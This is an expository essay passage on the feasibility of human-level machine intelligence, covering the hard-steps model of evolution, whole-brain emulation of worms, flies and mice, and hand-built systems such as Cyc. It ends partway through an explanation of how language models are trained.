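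The total could still be high, because these lineages may have shared a lucky inheritance. Their common ancestor already had neurons, and nervous systems like theirs evolved only once. Such an inheritance can go unnoticed. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages and differ greatly in structure, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had. The wormlike ancestor may have had some equally obscure feature that later made large, adaptable brains possible. Similar behaviour also doesn't prove that the brains work in similar ways. A chess program beats people at chess with methods that engineers cannot easily extend to other tasks, and an octopus's brain might likewise be a poor starting point for human-level intelligence.

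Convergent evolution has not brought any other living species to the human level. None writes or does science, so a hard step may separate people from crows and elephants. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) suggest in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* that language could have been such a step. Human language lets people combine expressions into larger ones without limit. If that ability required a particular combination of genetic variants, none useful alone, natural selection could not have assembled it piece by piece. They acknowledge that other researchers think language evolved gradually under selection, as eyes did.

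On the other side, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, cite a comparative study that found no higher cognitive ability in people that lacks a precursor in other animals. They add that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among people's close relatives. *Homo sapiens* may then have driven the others to extinction, although researchers still debate whether this happened to the Neanderthals. The first species to develop technology may usually prevent others from following it. If so, that species would be alone even if the last step was easy, so the absence of rivals is only weak evidence that the step was hard.

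### The hard-steps model

The timing of evolution provides a different kind of evidence. Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion. Carter noticed that intelligence therefore took about as long to evolve as Earth will remain habitable. This is surprising because the pace of evolution depends on biology and the Sun's lifetime on nuclear physics, so there is no obvious reason for the two times to be similar.

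Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if planets stayed habitable indefinitely. If the average were far shorter than the time planets actually stay habitable, people would probably have appeared when Earth was much younger. The two times could be about the same, but that would be a coincidence. If the average were far longer, most planets would become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved, and the few where it evolved in time would usually have needed much of their habitable period. Carter thought this last case was the best explanation and concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

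His model attributes the rarity to a small number of "hard steps". Each is necessary for intelligence, can occur only after the one before it, and would on average take longer than the planet's habitable period. Suppose that there are n hard steps and that step i has a small, constant chance λᵢ of occurring per unit of time. The probability that all of them have occurred by time t is then approximately

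λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ / n!

Observers exist only on planets where the steps finish within the habitable period H. The probability that such a planet had finished them by time t is this expression divided by its value at H. The chances λᵢ and the n! cancel, leaving (t/H)ⁿ. When intelligence appeared can therefore be evidence of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard they were.

The economist Robin Hanson compared this to picking locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and you hear about it only if they succeed. Even if one of the locks takes a million years to open on average, in the rare successful attempts it will have taken only 0.2 or 0.3 of an hour, much as would a lock that takes ten hours on average.

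About 80 per cent of Earth's habitable period had passed when people appeared. With four hard steps, the chance of completing them all at least that early is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. With seven it is 21 per cent, and with twenty about 1 per cent. Carter proposed one or two hard steps because he assumed that Earth would remain habitable for about ten billion years in total. Later estimates of the habitable period are shorter, so they are consistent with more hard steps.

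Shulman and Bostrom draw two conclusions that help the evolutionary argument. First, luck cannot have sped up evolution at hundreds or thousands of separate points, so ordinary natural selection must have produced the changes between a few hard steps. Second, hard steps tend to be widely spaced, so there was probably at most one in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. But the model puts no limit on how improbable a single step can be, so one is enough to make intelligence as rare as Hard Intelligence requires.

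Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reversed the calculation by fixing the number of transitions at four (the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and estimating how long each would take on average. They started by giving each order of magnitude for these times equal probability, then corrected for people only being able to observe a history in which all four transitions happened in time. They found that the average times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

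How far the average transition times exceed Earth's lifetime depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Once an average time is much longer than Earth's lifetime, a trillion years fits the data about as well as a trillion trillion. The result then reflects the longest time the researchers were willing to consider. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list what would overturn their conclusion, including a model that explains why the transitions took hundreds of millions of years without appealing to rare chance events.

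### The reassessment by Mills and colleagues

Mills and colleagues, who study the history of the Earth and its life, propose such a model. Carter had dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves quickly partly because he could not think of anything that would have delayed people's arrival. They suggest a lack of oxygen. The atmosphere contained almost none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level to live permanently, and the atmosphere did not stay above that until about 400 million years ago. On this estimate, Earth has been suitable for people for only the last 9 per cent of its history. People appeared late because the planet took a long time to become habitable for them, so their lateness need not mean that any step was improbable.

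Supporters of hard steps also point out that several crucial innovations seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues examine the five that researchers propose most often: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They offer two other explanations for why each appears unique. An innovation may have evolved several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out and leaving no recognisable trace. Or the first lineage to develop it may have taken over the available habitats and resources, or changed the environment so much that nothing else could repeat the step. For example, life may have started in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to it.

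Extinction can hide a repeated innovation. The chloroplasts of plants and algae descend from bacteria that another cell absorbed more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures in the same way about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody could tell from fossils that the event had happened twice.

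Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They acknowledge that their five candidates are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, as Carter's model predicts. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to have been likely. If oxygen rarely builds up on planets like Earth, intelligence still depends on geological luck.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends Carter's approach while accepting that the environment caused long delays. He adds periods after a hard step during which the next one cannot occur, because the planet is still changing. If these delays total D, the average time of the last step is

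(nH + D) / (n + 1)

If the habitable period is 5.7 billion years and there are no delays, four hard steps best fit the date when people appeared. With delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls to between two and three steps. Watson counts the emergence of people as one of these, which leaves one or two in the distant past. His preferred candidates for those are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells.

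Astronomers may be able to test part of this disagreement by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life. Very few planets have them if Watson is right, but they should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if Mills and colleagues are right. Astronomers would have to rule out chemical reactions that produce oxygen without life.

However, finding them would reveal little about the final step to human intelligence. Watson considers that step unlikely because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. The history of oxygen explains why there were no people a billion years ago, but not why no such species is known to have appeared during 400 million years when the air was suitable. Chance could explain that gap, but so could a long series of small improvements to brains, each fairly likely once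 the previous one was in place.

### What Earth's luck means for engineers

Some of the luck evolution may have needed is irrelevant to building a machine. Engineers have electricity and computers, so they do not have to invent photosynthesis or complex cells. If some of these early events were hard steps, intelligent life would be rare, but AI would be no harder to build. There would also be fewer hard steps left for the later period in which brains developed. Shulman notes that human-level machines might then follow machines with the abilities of a mouse or chimpanzee with little warning. Luck in the origin of neurons or the final step to human intelligence would matter more, because engineers might face the same problem.

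A problem that is hard for evolution can be easy for people. Shulman's examples are fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which people achieved with the help of theory and planning. Natural selection has much more time and far larger populations, but it is limited to small changes that are useful straight away. When evolution has solved a problem, that puts an upper limit on how difficult the problem is. The limit is useful to engineers if evolution typically succeeds on an Earth-like planet within a few billion years, but it is too high to be useful if evolution needs 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets.

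Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the argument from problem difficulty therefore needs independent evidence about what engineers can do. They also point out that someone who is confident that engineers could solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution does not need the evolutionary argument.

None of this affects whether human-level machine intelligence is possible in principle. If the mind is wholly physical, the human brain shows that a physical system can have human-level intelligence. If the brain also evolved by a natural process, such a system can arise without a designer or anyone who understands how it works. Both conclusions hold however unlikely it was that human intelligence would evolve.

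If Hard Intelligence is true, a computer simulation of evolution on a single Earth-like planet would almost certainly fail to produce human-level intelligence. Researchers who copied a human brain would not need the same luck, because they would start with something that evolution had already produced.

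## Copying and reverse engineering the brain

In principle, people could copy a brain without a theory of intelligence, much as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. They would still have to know how neurons and synapses behave. Engineers who want to reuse only the brain's principles, in a machine that otherwise looks nothing like a brain, need to measure less but understand more.

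### From a living brain to a running model

Whole-brain emulation begins with recording neural activity in a living animal. The usual method is calcium imaging. Researchers give the animal a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, and film the glow through a microscope. They can follow many neurons at once, but at 1 to 30 frames per second they miss most individual spikes. Electrodes can time each spike to the millisecond, but they record from a few thousand cells at most.

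The next stage destroys the brain. Researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a job known as proofreading. The result is a connectome. But electron microscopy reveals few of the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a cell fires.

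Modellers have to infer these missing properties. They choose equations for the neurons and synapses, then adjust the parameters until the model's activity matches the recordings. Many different settings can fit the same recording, so researchers also need to intervene, for example by switching on chosen neurons with light (optogenetics) and watching which others respond. A fly brain of 140,000 neurons contains about 20 billion ordered pairs to test. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Pospisil's group has proposed testing only the pairs joined by a synapse, about 0.01 per cent of the total. That would leave some two million to test, provided that unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other.

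Finally, the model needs a body and surroundings, because an animal's movements change what it senses next. Researchers can then check whether the model behaves like the real animal in situations they did not use to fit it.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by 2026 | Neurons recorded together, cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, several times | about half |
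| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | about 80 per cent |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | whole brain and nerve cord | roughly the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre out of 420–460 | up to a million, or just over 1 per cent |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre | tiny samples from patients |

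*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a web summary of a longer review, lists the requirements for a minimal brain emulation. It must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their synapses and represent different types of cell. Each neuron must be at least a point that adds up its inputs and fires, and the model must run on the timescale of spikes. The list doesn't mention learning, so a model could qualify without being able to form memories. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who coordinated the review, asks for more, including hormones, some cells other than neurons, and wiring that changes with activity. No existing model has everything on his list. A human-level machine has to learn new skills, so an emulation at that level would need at least some of these additions.

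*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to brain emulation. The shortage is worst for recordings of brain activity. Researchers can take years to photograph dead tissue, but they have to record a living brain without overheating or cutting it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to make complete recordings of mammalian brains infeasible for the foreseeable future. They therefore propose to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then apply what they learn to larger brains.

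The larval zebrafish is a promising place to start because it is transparent. One team filmed about 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other sights. The team is also mapping the same fish's wiring. Very few datasets combine activity and wiring from one individual. Without such data, modellers have to fit one animal's activity to another's connections.

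### Why the worm's map did not produce a working worm

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons by the traditional count, though Zanichelli and colleagues use a count of 300. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work. It included some 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where electrical signals pass directly between cells. Yet by 2025 no model had reproduced the worm's full range of behaviour.

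One reason is that the map showed where the connections were but not what most of them did. Researchers have to dissect a millimetre-long worm to measure its neurons' electrical properties directly, and they have done this for only a few cells. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, had to fill many gaps with values inferred from other species. In its simulation the neurons drove the body, but the body sent no information back to them.

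Worm neurons also communicate in ways that a wiring diagram leaves out. They release more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to cells with no synaptic connection to the sender. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the anatomy suggested, partly because neurons also signal outside synapses.

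The 1986 map was also a composite of several animals. In later comparisons, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections differed between worms of the same age and sex. This variation makes it harder to combine data from different individuals, but it is mildly encouraging for emulation. Worms with different wiring can all crawl and find food, so these behaviours cannot depend on every synapse being in one exact place.

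Newer models do better. BAAIWorm, from 2024, simulates 136 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The body sends sensory feedback to the neurons, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. But its builders used optimisation to choose synapse properties that made the network's activity resemble recordings, and a good match doesn't show that they found the real values.

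Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the biology. The networks' predictions stayed accurate for roughly 20 time steps. In the best-scaling networks, doubling the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57, and predicting 180 steps ahead would need data from around 8,400 worms. The history of research on the worm is good evidence that a connectome isn't enough by itself, but much weaker evidence against emulation, because nobody has yet had the other measurements emulation requires.

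### A fly brain from its wiring

The fruit fly shows how much a connectome can nevertheless explain. FlyWire, a map of an adult female's brain, took about 33 person-years of proofreading. Using this map, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Each neuron follows the same two equations:

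dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has recently received. The voltage leaks back towards rest over a time T of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, g changes after a short delay by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two. The change is positive if the sender excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. Other researchers had used software to predict from the microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits. A neuron whose voltage reaches −45 millivolts fires and returns to rest. By these equations, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so firing usually takes several inputs close together in time.

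Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one value, the 0.275 millivolts, to fit the fly's behaviour. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 to about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They took the other values from earlier measurements and models and did no training.

To check that the wiring mattered, they shuffled the strengths of the connections at random. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled wiring. They also tested predictions about circuits they had not used to set the parameter. In the model, a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies to low concentrations of salt instead suppressed feeding, except when the sugar was very strong. Experiments with living flies confirmed both predictions. Two groups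 of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connected directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses, but only the first group activated it strongly, both in the model and in real flies. Someone who only counted synapses would probably have expected both groups to activate it.

Of the model's 164 predictions that experimenters could check, 91 per cent were correct. The figure is this high partly because 106 of the predictions came from a single test, in which Shiu and colleagues activated different cell types with light to see whether each made the fly extend its proboscis. Most did not, so answering "no" every time would have been correct for 92 cell types, compared with the model's 101. Without this test, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent.

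The failures seem to involve features of the brain that the model leaves out. No neuron in the model fires without input, so a neuron that works by silencing another may have nothing to silence. One cell type, called Phantom, triggers feeding in real flies, perhaps by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron, but it has no effect in the model. Predictions also failed for a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

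Measured against the minimal criteria, the model has nearly all the neurons, a real connectome and spikes, but it barely represents different cell types. Its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. It also has no hunger and cannot learn. Capturing some short pathways from sensation to movement is a real achievement, but the model is far from simulating a complete fly.

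### Simulated bodies and viral flies

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have given this brain model a body. Its statement in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* describes a demonstration that builds on Shiu's model and on NeuroMechFly, a detailed physical simulation of a fly. Shiu works at Eon and owns equity in it. Eon says the brain model predicts motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, which matches the 101 correct answers out of 106 in the proboscis test but is higher than the published overall figure of 91 per cent.

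A simulated body can make a brain model look more complete than it is. The FlyWire map covers the fly's brain but not its ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries motor signals to the legs and wings. A simulated body connected to this map therefore needs another source of those signals. If engineers supply a ready-made walking controller, a realistic gait is evidence that the controller is good, and the brain model may contribute little more than a command to start or turn.

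A newer map covers the male fruit fly's central nervous system, including the nerve cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in *Cell* in September 2026, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, lists 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports about 125 million synaptic connections and describes the map as the largest so far by number of neurons. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

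Within days, programmers were posting videos of "fly brains" playing the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the source code behind such videos and concluded, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), that nobody had uploaded a fly. He found that most of the demonstrations he could trace did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* player had trained heavily on one track, could not play others and made little use of visual input. Mineault called the connectome "beside the point" where other programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of it, or had adjusted it by the methods used to train neural networks.

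The shuffling test that Shiu and colleagues used would help settle such claims. If a programmer replaced the fly's wiring with random wiring, retrained the system and found that it played the game equally well, the fly's wiring would not explain its success. Mineault thinks a full sensorimotor loop in an intact connectome is still a research problem, though he expects that some of the public's experiments may turn into real science.

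### What a mouse and a human brain would cost

A perfect copy of a fly's brain would still be less intelligent than a person. To reach human level by copying alone, researchers would have to scale the whole process up to a human brain, probably copying a mouse brain first.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading, according to Schons's essay for Asimov Press. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks people could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

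He bases this on three advances. In expansion microscopy, a swelling gel enlarges the tissue, here about twenty times, so that cheaper light microscopes can resolve its connections. Protein barcodes give neurons distinct colours, which helps match separated pieces of the same cell. PATHFINDER, a program from Google, can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate a single process would need roughly 6.5 million hours for a mouse brain, so about 150 would have to run continuously to finish in five years.

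A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so Schons's budget allows about $1.40 per neuron, with everything included. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at roughly $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and $100 in recent zebrafish projects. The estimate therefore assumes a further seventyfold reduction. That isn't absurd given how far costs have already fallen, but mouse neurons are large and intricately branched, and the new methods have not yet worked together on anything close to a whole mouse brain. Current projects aim for only ten cubic millimetres.

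At $1.40 per neuron, a human connectome would cost about $120 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over two thousand times as much as those of a mouse brain. Money and storage might become less of a problem as technology improves. Recording the neurons' activity seems harder, because surgeons can place electrodes in only a few small areas of a patient's brain, and they cannot record every neuron and then slice the brain up. Modellers would have to infer what most of the cells do from their appearance and molecules, using rules learned from other animals.

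A connectome is also only part of an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests the low hundreds of millions of dollars for an emulation project on an animal with under a million neurons, over $1 billion for a mouse and over $10 billion for a human, the last in "about a decade or more". The cost per neuron would have to fall below 12 cents for a human connectome alone to fit within $10 billion. Schons, who works to promote the field, expects the first human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades, but this depends on further breakthroughs and far more funding.

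### How much computing power a brain needs

Running the model raises separate problems. In their 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in real time at different levels of detail. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead asked how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, by any method.

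| What the computer has to reproduce | Operations per second (FLOPS) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's performance at tasks | 10¹⁵ probably enough | Carlsmith |
| Simple spiking neurons and their synapses | 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell | 10²⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
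| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | Sandberg and Bostrom |

One of Carlsmith's methods was to count the signals that pass through synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to represent the effect of each spike, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOPS. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOPS was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and thought it unlikely that more than 10²¹ was needed.

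A single advanced AI chip can already perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, hardware isn't preventing people from building a human-level machine, but they would still need to work out how to write the software. Emulation would avoid much of that problem by copying the brain, but the computer may have to reproduce a great deal of biology that a better-understood design could leave out.

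The 28 orders of magnitude between the first and last rows mostly reflect uncertainty about which details matter. Participants in the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap generally favoured a level between spiking neurons and cell chemistry, a range that still spans a factor of ten million. Estimates vary even for simple models. Zanichelli and colleagues put a mouse brain at about 0.1 petaFLOPS (10¹⁴ FLOPS) in their full review but at 5 to 10 petaFLOPS in the web summary.

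The limiting factor may be memory and communication between chips rather than raw speed. According to the web summary, a human brain model would need an estimated 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. A large AI chip holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take about 3,500 to 10,000 chips, which would have to exchange spikes constantly. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. It was not a copy of anyone's brain, because the researchers had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron only 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. But it does show that computers can handle a network of roughly this size.

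### Whether neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor

Extracting the brain's principles might take much less measurement if neuroscientists could recognise those principles in the data. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether they could, using a machine people already understood, the MOS 6502 microprocessor, which powered early home computers and the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced its wiring and simulated all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording ran the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulation and analysed it with methods neuroscientists use on brains.

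For example, they disabled one transistor at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Some transistors were essential for only one of the games. Each of these performs a small, general operation that happens to matter for that game, so it would be a mistake to call them "*Donkey Kong* transistors". They also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of a point on the screen, much as some neurons respond to particular sights, but this revealed little about what those transistors did. Other analyses picked up real features such as the chip's clock signal. None of the analyses produced an engineer's explanation of the processor, in terms of registers, arithmetic circuits and instructions.

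Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and an error-free record of every transistor, far more than anyone has for a brain. Their result therefore suggests that better data will not produce understanding without better theories and methods of analysis. It is less discouraging for emulation, because the enthusiasts had copied the chip closely enough to run its games by reproducing its parts and connections, without any of these analyses. But they knew exactly how a transistor works, and researchers still lack that sort of knowledge for many neurons and synapses.

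A brain might also be easier to analyse than a chip in some respects, because many parts of a brain specialise in one task, while a processor uses the same circuits for every program. In the 1990s theorists proposed that animals keep track of their heading with a ring of neurons, in which a patch of activity moves round as the animal turns. Researchers later found an arrangement of this kind in the fly, which Mineault describes as a physical ring of cells that serves as an internal compass. Neuroscientists had the theory before they had the detailed data, so they knew what to look for.

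### What AI has taken from neuroscience

AI has borrowed a few important ideas from the study of brains, most of them simple and several decades old. The artificial neuron goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as units that add up their inputs and fire when the total reaches a threshold. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built on this with the perceptron, a network that learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections.

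The clearest case of reverse engineering is the convolutional network. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at a certain angle in one place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere within a small region. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in 1980, alternating layers that detect a pattern with layers that tolerate changes in its position. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained networks with a similar structure to read handwritten digits in 1989, and later networks of this kind transformed image recognition. Fukushima used one fact about how the visual system is organised and left out nearly everything else, so he needed neither a connectome nor a detailed model of the cell.

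Computer science has also helped neuroscientists to understand the brain. Computer scientists drew partly on psychologists' theories of how animals learn to develop temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the gap between successive predictions of reward. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used this existing algorithm to interpret the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys, and showed that the neurons fire as if they signalled the same gap.

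Other central parts of modern AI owe little to the brain. Backpropagation, the calculation on which gradient descent relies, became standard in the 1980s although nobody knew of a mechanism by which the brain could do the same. Francis Crick criticised it for this in 1989. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, came from work on machine translation in 2017 and was designed to run efficiently on parallel hardware. These examples show that engineers can make great progress without neuroscience, though it may still have more to offer.

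Connectomes may allow more detailed borrowing. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system, with about 45,000 neurons in 721 repeating columns. They set the unknown properties of the cells and synapses by training the network to detect motion in film clips. After training, the simulated neurons responded in many of the ways measured in real flies, and some responded to movement in one direction, as their real counterparts do. The match depended on the correct wiring and on knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit. The wiring and a task were thus enough to recover a good deal of information that electron microscopy had not captured.

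It is unclear how far this would work for a human brain. Mineault points out that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that wiring determines much of what their circuits do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does comes from learning. An adult human connectome would mix the results of decades of experience with whatever lets people learn. Engineers who want to build a new mind rather than copy an existing one may find the rules by which synapses change more useful than a connectome.

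## Designing intelligence by hand and by training

Engineers can also try to build an intelligent machine without measuring a brain. In the early decades of AI, many expected to write the machine's knowledge and rules themselves. Most now choose the general form of a network and use training to set the details.

### Cyc

The largest attempt to write intelligence by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give a computer common sense by writing down everyday facts. One such fact, from Lenat (1995), is that people have to be awake to eat. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Textbooks rarely state such things because their readers already know them.

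*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the Cyc team found this knowledge. They might take a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers immediately see that the wet head is the horse's, so they must know that horses have heads and barns do not. A team member would generalise this to "animals have heads", check for conflicts with what Cyc already contained, and enter the rule in a formal logical language. Nearly all the rules have exceptions, so most hold only by default.

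Cyc draws conclusions by chaining rules together. Suppose that someone sees their daughter take her first step, and a user asks whether that person is smiling. The relevant rules include these:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
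- People smile when something makes them happy.

The program assumes that the person is not smiling, combines this assumption with the rules until it reaches a contradiction, and concludes that the person is probably smiling. It can then print every step as an explanation.

One well-chosen rule can replace a great many others. The team gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one rule for telling when two groups in it do not overlap. Writing a separate rule for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, such as that a moose is not a mouse, would have taken on the order of a hundred million rules.

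Speed was a harder problem, because reasoning in a logic as expressive as English is extremely slow. Cyc's general theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. They relied instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one that balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer. People therefore had to supply many of Cyc's reasoning methods as well as its knowledge.

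*CYC*, Lenat's 1995 overview of the Cyc project, reports about a million handwritten rules after 100 person-years of work. By 2023 the team had spent 2,000 person-years and entered tens of millions of rules. The system found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing using an organisational chart that showed two people had once sat next to each other. But Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading and by running its own experiments. Yuxi Liu, in an essay excerpted in mjtsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), concludes that Cyc never reached that point and puts the cost at $200 million.

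That is small compared with current spending on AI, so Cyc does not prove that nobody could write a human-level program by hand. However, Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total because their work became less coherent, and more money would not have solved that problem. Lenat still defended Cyc in 2023, but he had come to think that a trustworthy general AI would need to combine Cyc's methods with those of language models.

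### Dreyfus on skill

Lenat and Marcus concede that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that much of human intelligence is like this. According to Prospect's *Hubert L Dreyfus (1927-2017)*, he rejected the view that programmers need only work out the rules people follow when they think and act. He argued that intelligent action is best seen in skills such as driving or dribbling a basketball, and he examined how adults learn them.

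Dreyfus distinguished five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. A competent driver can tell which facts matter in a situation. *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (Dreyfus, 1998) describes a proficient driver on a slip road who knows "by the seat of your pants" that the car is going too fast, but still has to reason about part of the response. An expert's response is intuitive too. If Dreyfus is right, experts who try to state their rules for a programmer will mostly give the rules they followed as learners, and a program built from those rules will perform like a learner.

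Experts might still follow rules unconsciously, but even if they don't, the conclusion applies only to programs that contain rules about the skill. The mathematician Seymour Papert made a similar point in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (The Daily Papert). He argued that the philosophers Dreyfus relied on would be relevant to whether robots are feasible only if computers had to conform to simple models of behaviour, which they don't. A computer running a trained network follows exact rules for adding and multiplying, but it doesn't need a rule about when to brake. So Dreyfus's argument counts against Cyc's method much more than against computers.

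### What people choose and what training finds

A large language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a second step transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

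Engineers fix the size of this structure in advance. If each list has d numbers, a standard layer has about 4d² adjustable numbers for attention and 8d² for the second step. OpenAI built GPT-3, its language model of 2020, with 96 layers and d = 12,288, which gives

12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion

adjustable numbers, or parameters. The engineers chose the 96 and the 12,288. They did not choose the values of the 174 billion parameters, most of which start out random.

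They also chose the objective, which is to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. If the network gives the correct token a probability p, its error is −ln p. Suppose that it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after "The capital of France is". The error is 1.61, and it would fall to 0.69 if the probability rose to 0.5. Gradient descent then adjusts each parameter θ according to its effect on the error L:

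new θ = θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

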